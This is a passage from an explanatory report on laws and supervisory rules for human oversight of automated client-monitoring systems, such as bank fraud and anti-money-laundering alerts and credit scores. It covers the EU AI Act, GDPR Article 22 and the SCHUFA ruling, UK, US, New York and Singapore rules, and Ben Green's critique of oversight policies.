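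Staff and clients need a way to report a worry to a person who must read it and give a reason for closing it. Software can sort these reports by urgency, but it should not close them because the client has a good score or already has an alert. A repeated report should count as new information. TD Bank, which told branches to stop reporting certain customers, shows how much an organisation can lose without this safeguard, but one case doesn't show that the safeguard works. A drawback is that some reports will be mistaken or malicious, like those from feuding parents in Allegheny County.

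**Authority to change thresholds.** A test is pointless if nobody can act on the result, as with the country rules at TD Bank. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists "causal power", the ability to influence what the system does, as one condition for effective oversight. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says that people who challenge a bank's models need the standing and influence to bring about change. Both sources offer reasoned principles, not experimental results.

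Such authority also needs limits, because a manager under pressure could use it to shrink the queue. CBUAE tells banks to restrict access to their monitoring systems and to require senior approval for changes. I would make thresholds harder to raise than to lower, because cases missed after an unjustified increase may stay hidden until somebody looks for them, whereas staff soon notice the false alerts that follow an unnecessary reduction.

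## What laws and supervisors require of human oversight

Most laws on automated decisions require an organisation to have a person who can question or overrule the software, but few require evidence that this person catches its mistakes. The strictest European rules also don't cover many client-monitoring systems, including most of the software that banks use to detect fraud and money laundering.

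### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses. AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices, can also count as high-risk. The table shows how the Act applies to several kinds of client monitoring.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
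|---|---|---|
| Credit score for an individual | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Software that helps a public body grant, reduce or withdraw benefits | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Prediction of reoffending by people on parole | Usually | Annex III lists such predictions by law enforcement |
| A bank's detection of financial fraud | No | Annex III excludes it from the entry on credit scoring |
| A bank's monitoring for money laundering | Generally not | Annex III does not list it |
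| A software supplier's customer health score | No | Annex III does not list it |
| Risk score at a child-abuse hotline | Unclear | Annex III covers eligibility for public services, but families do not apply to be investigated |

The Act applies only to AI, and its introductory recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A fixed cash-deposit filter or an ankle bracelet's tamper alert is therefore probably outside the Act, whatever its purpose. Providers can argue that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, as most client scores do.

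Software can become high-risk when its use changes. A bank that used its fraud model to decide who gets a loan would be assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. A supplier that used an AI health score to rate its own account managers might also be running a high-risk system, because Annex III lists software that evaluates employees' performance.

The exclusion for fraud detection applies however much harm an error causes. Someone whose bank freezes their account after a false fraud alert may suffer more than someone who is refused a credit card, but only credit scoring is classed as high-risk. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will partly fill this gap from July 2027. It will let banks use AI in deciding whether to accept, keep or drop a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. Customers will be able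 to ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights will not cover suspicious activity reports.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

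### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists five things the system must let reviewers do. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

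| Reviewers must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | An analyst knows that the software receives no cheque data |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A caseworker opens the file despite a "low risk" label |
| Interpret the output correctly | A screener knows that a score of 20 is a rank and not a probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A loan officer can approve an applicant with a poor score |
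| Interrupt the system | A manager can stop software from closing alerts |

Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could meet the duty on automation bias with a warning and some training, although a similar warning did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, so training that followed its wording closely could make staff more likely to dismiss correct alerts.

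*EU AI Act human oversight*, a reference page on the Act, notes that Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that reviewers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are stronger than those in the 2021 proposal. Deployers must also monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

This article matters more for client management because the deployer controls workloads, targets and the paperwork for an override. A provider can supply an override button, but it cannot give a caseworker time to read the file. However, the Act sets no minimum time per alert and no maximum caseload, so "support" could mean very little.

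The Act also leaves open what counts as effective oversight. Langer and colleagues write that it is still difficult to define clear standards for when oversight works or when a reviewer has recognised automation bias. Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and not for client alerts. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

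### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the systems that the AI Act leaves out, if they process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An alert that only leads an analyst to open a file would rarely have such an effect, but an automatic account closure could.

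Organisations can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

European data-protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

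The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it explained the general method but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

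The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the lender could not have explained it.

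The ruling matters to any organisation that buys scores about its clients. If a bank closed nearly every account that a supplier's software rated as high-risk, the supplier might be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though a bank employee closed each account. But the Court did not define "draws strongly" as a percentage, and the case concerned credit scores.

How often staff agree with a score does not show how much it influences them. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score led to about 5 extra refusals. If they would have refused 40, it led to about 55. The lender could estimate how many they would have refused without the score by having staff judge a sample of applications before they see it.

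The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

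British law allows solely automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, and mainly restricts those that use sensitive data such as health records. When a solely automated decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

Both laws give organisations a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role. If a bank can show that an employee was meaningfully involved in closing an account, the customer loses these rights but keeps other data-protection rights. A bank could point to a high override rate as evidence of involvement. But a reviewer can influence decisions and still judge cases poorly, and neither law makes accuracy part of the test.

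### American guidance on bank models

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued new guidance on model risk, known as SR 26-2, in April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, the guidance replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use against money laundering. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

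SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes fixed rules without such a theory behind them. A filter that flags $30,000 of cash deposits in 15 days is probably outside the guidance, though it might count as a model if the bank used statistical analysis to design it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore use a fixed rule to raise alerts and a language model to close them without either falling under the guidance. The regulators say the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools.

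SR 26-2 keeps the principle of "effective challenge" from the 2011 guidance. Objective experts should examine a model critically throughout its life, and they need enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. The Federal Reserve also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and says users benefit from supplementing those outputs with other information. But effective challenge applies to the model, not to each alert, so a bank could validate its model thoroughly and never find out that its analysts dismiss half of the correct alerts.

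The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Banks also have a separate legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme, which must include independent testing. TD Bank was penalised for failing to run an adequate one.

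New York State has a more specific rule. Part 504 of its financial regulations requires the banks it supervises to test transaction monitoring from end to end, before and after it goes live. Where relevant, the tests must cover the data feeds, the logic of the rules and the resulting alerts, and the bank must keep checking whether its thresholds still make sense. The board or a senior officer certifies compliance every year. Unlike SR 26-2, Part 504 covers monitoring based on fixed rules. It also requires written procedures for investigating alerts, but it does not require banks to measure how accurately analysts judge them.

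### Singapore's guidelines

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that apply more widely, to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. When MAS announced the draft, it said that this would include generative AI and AI agents (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2025). The guidelines probably cover anti-money-laundering software, since banks there commonly use machine learning for that work, according to an earlier MAS paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024).

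An institution must keep an inventory of its AI systems that names the people accountable for each one. It must also assess how much harm poor performance could do and how much autonomy each system has. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that MAS expects stricter controls for uses with a large effect on customers, such as credit decisions. The institution remains accountable for AI it buys, so a bank could not blame a supplier for a faulty alert.

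Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the starting date for the expectations on governance and risk assessment, and 7 October 2028 for those on controls throughout a system's life, including testing and human oversight. Banks will therefore have to list and assess their systems a year before they have to meet the expectations on human oversight.

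Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* explains that the draft expected oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions to document human interventions. A bank could use these records to check its reviewers, but only if experts re-examined some of the decisions. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than legislation. Breaching them is not an offence in itself, though MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses an institution's risk.

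### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems look safe

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He reviews research showing that people often cannot, since they follow wrong recommendations, reject correct ones, and struggle to judge when an algorithm is reliable.

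In Green's view, oversight rules also help agencies justify using flawed algorithms. An agency can reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, even though that person corrects few of the algorithm's errors. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the agency's case.

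Allegheny County's experience partly counters the claim that people cannot check a tool's output. Its hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, but they could check the original records and had experience from before the tool was introduced. This supports a rule that requires such access and experience, but not an assumption that any reviewer will catch errors.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that, besides catching errors, an employee can listen to a client, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. These are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not justify using a less accurate system because a person will correct it. Human involvement can also be expensive. Wei You Pan, writing in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human review accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.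 He argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human check controls.

The AI Act is less open to Green's criticism than Article 22 of the GDPR, which may not apply at all if a person is involved in the decision. The Act makes human oversight one requirement among several, and according to the European Commission's text, oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the others have been met. A provider must still meet the requirements on data quality and accuracy even if a person will review the results.

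Green's remedy also has a drawback. A small agency may not have enough cases to prove that its reviewers catch errors, and its staff would work without the software while it tried. If they made worse decisions without it, the delay would harm clients. A supervisor could reduce this problem by asking for stronger evidence where mistakes do more damage, and by allowing a limited trial to gather that evidence.

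The next table compares the rules by the evidence they require.

| Rule | Role of people | Must the organisation prove that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained reviewers with authority and support | Not expressly, but the system must allow "effective" oversight |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer with real influence keeps a decision outside the rule | No |
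| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Meaningful intervention to ensure accuracy | Not expressly, but accuracy is the stated purpose |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Meaningful involvement keeps a decision outside the rule | No |
| SR 26-2 | Independent experts challenge the model | No, and the guidance is not enforceable |
| New York's Part 504 | Staff investigate alerts under written procedures | No, but it must test the software |
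| Singapore's guidelines | Oversight in proportion to risk | Not expressly, but testing is among the expected controls |

An organisation could formally meet several of these requirements even if its reviewers do more harm than good. The team in the earlier example that dismissed alerts at random could still have had training, authority and a high override rate. A supervisor could identify such a team by asking for a sample of its decisions to be re-examined. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives supervisors a basis for asking this about high-risk systems in Europe, but only once the postponed duties take effect.
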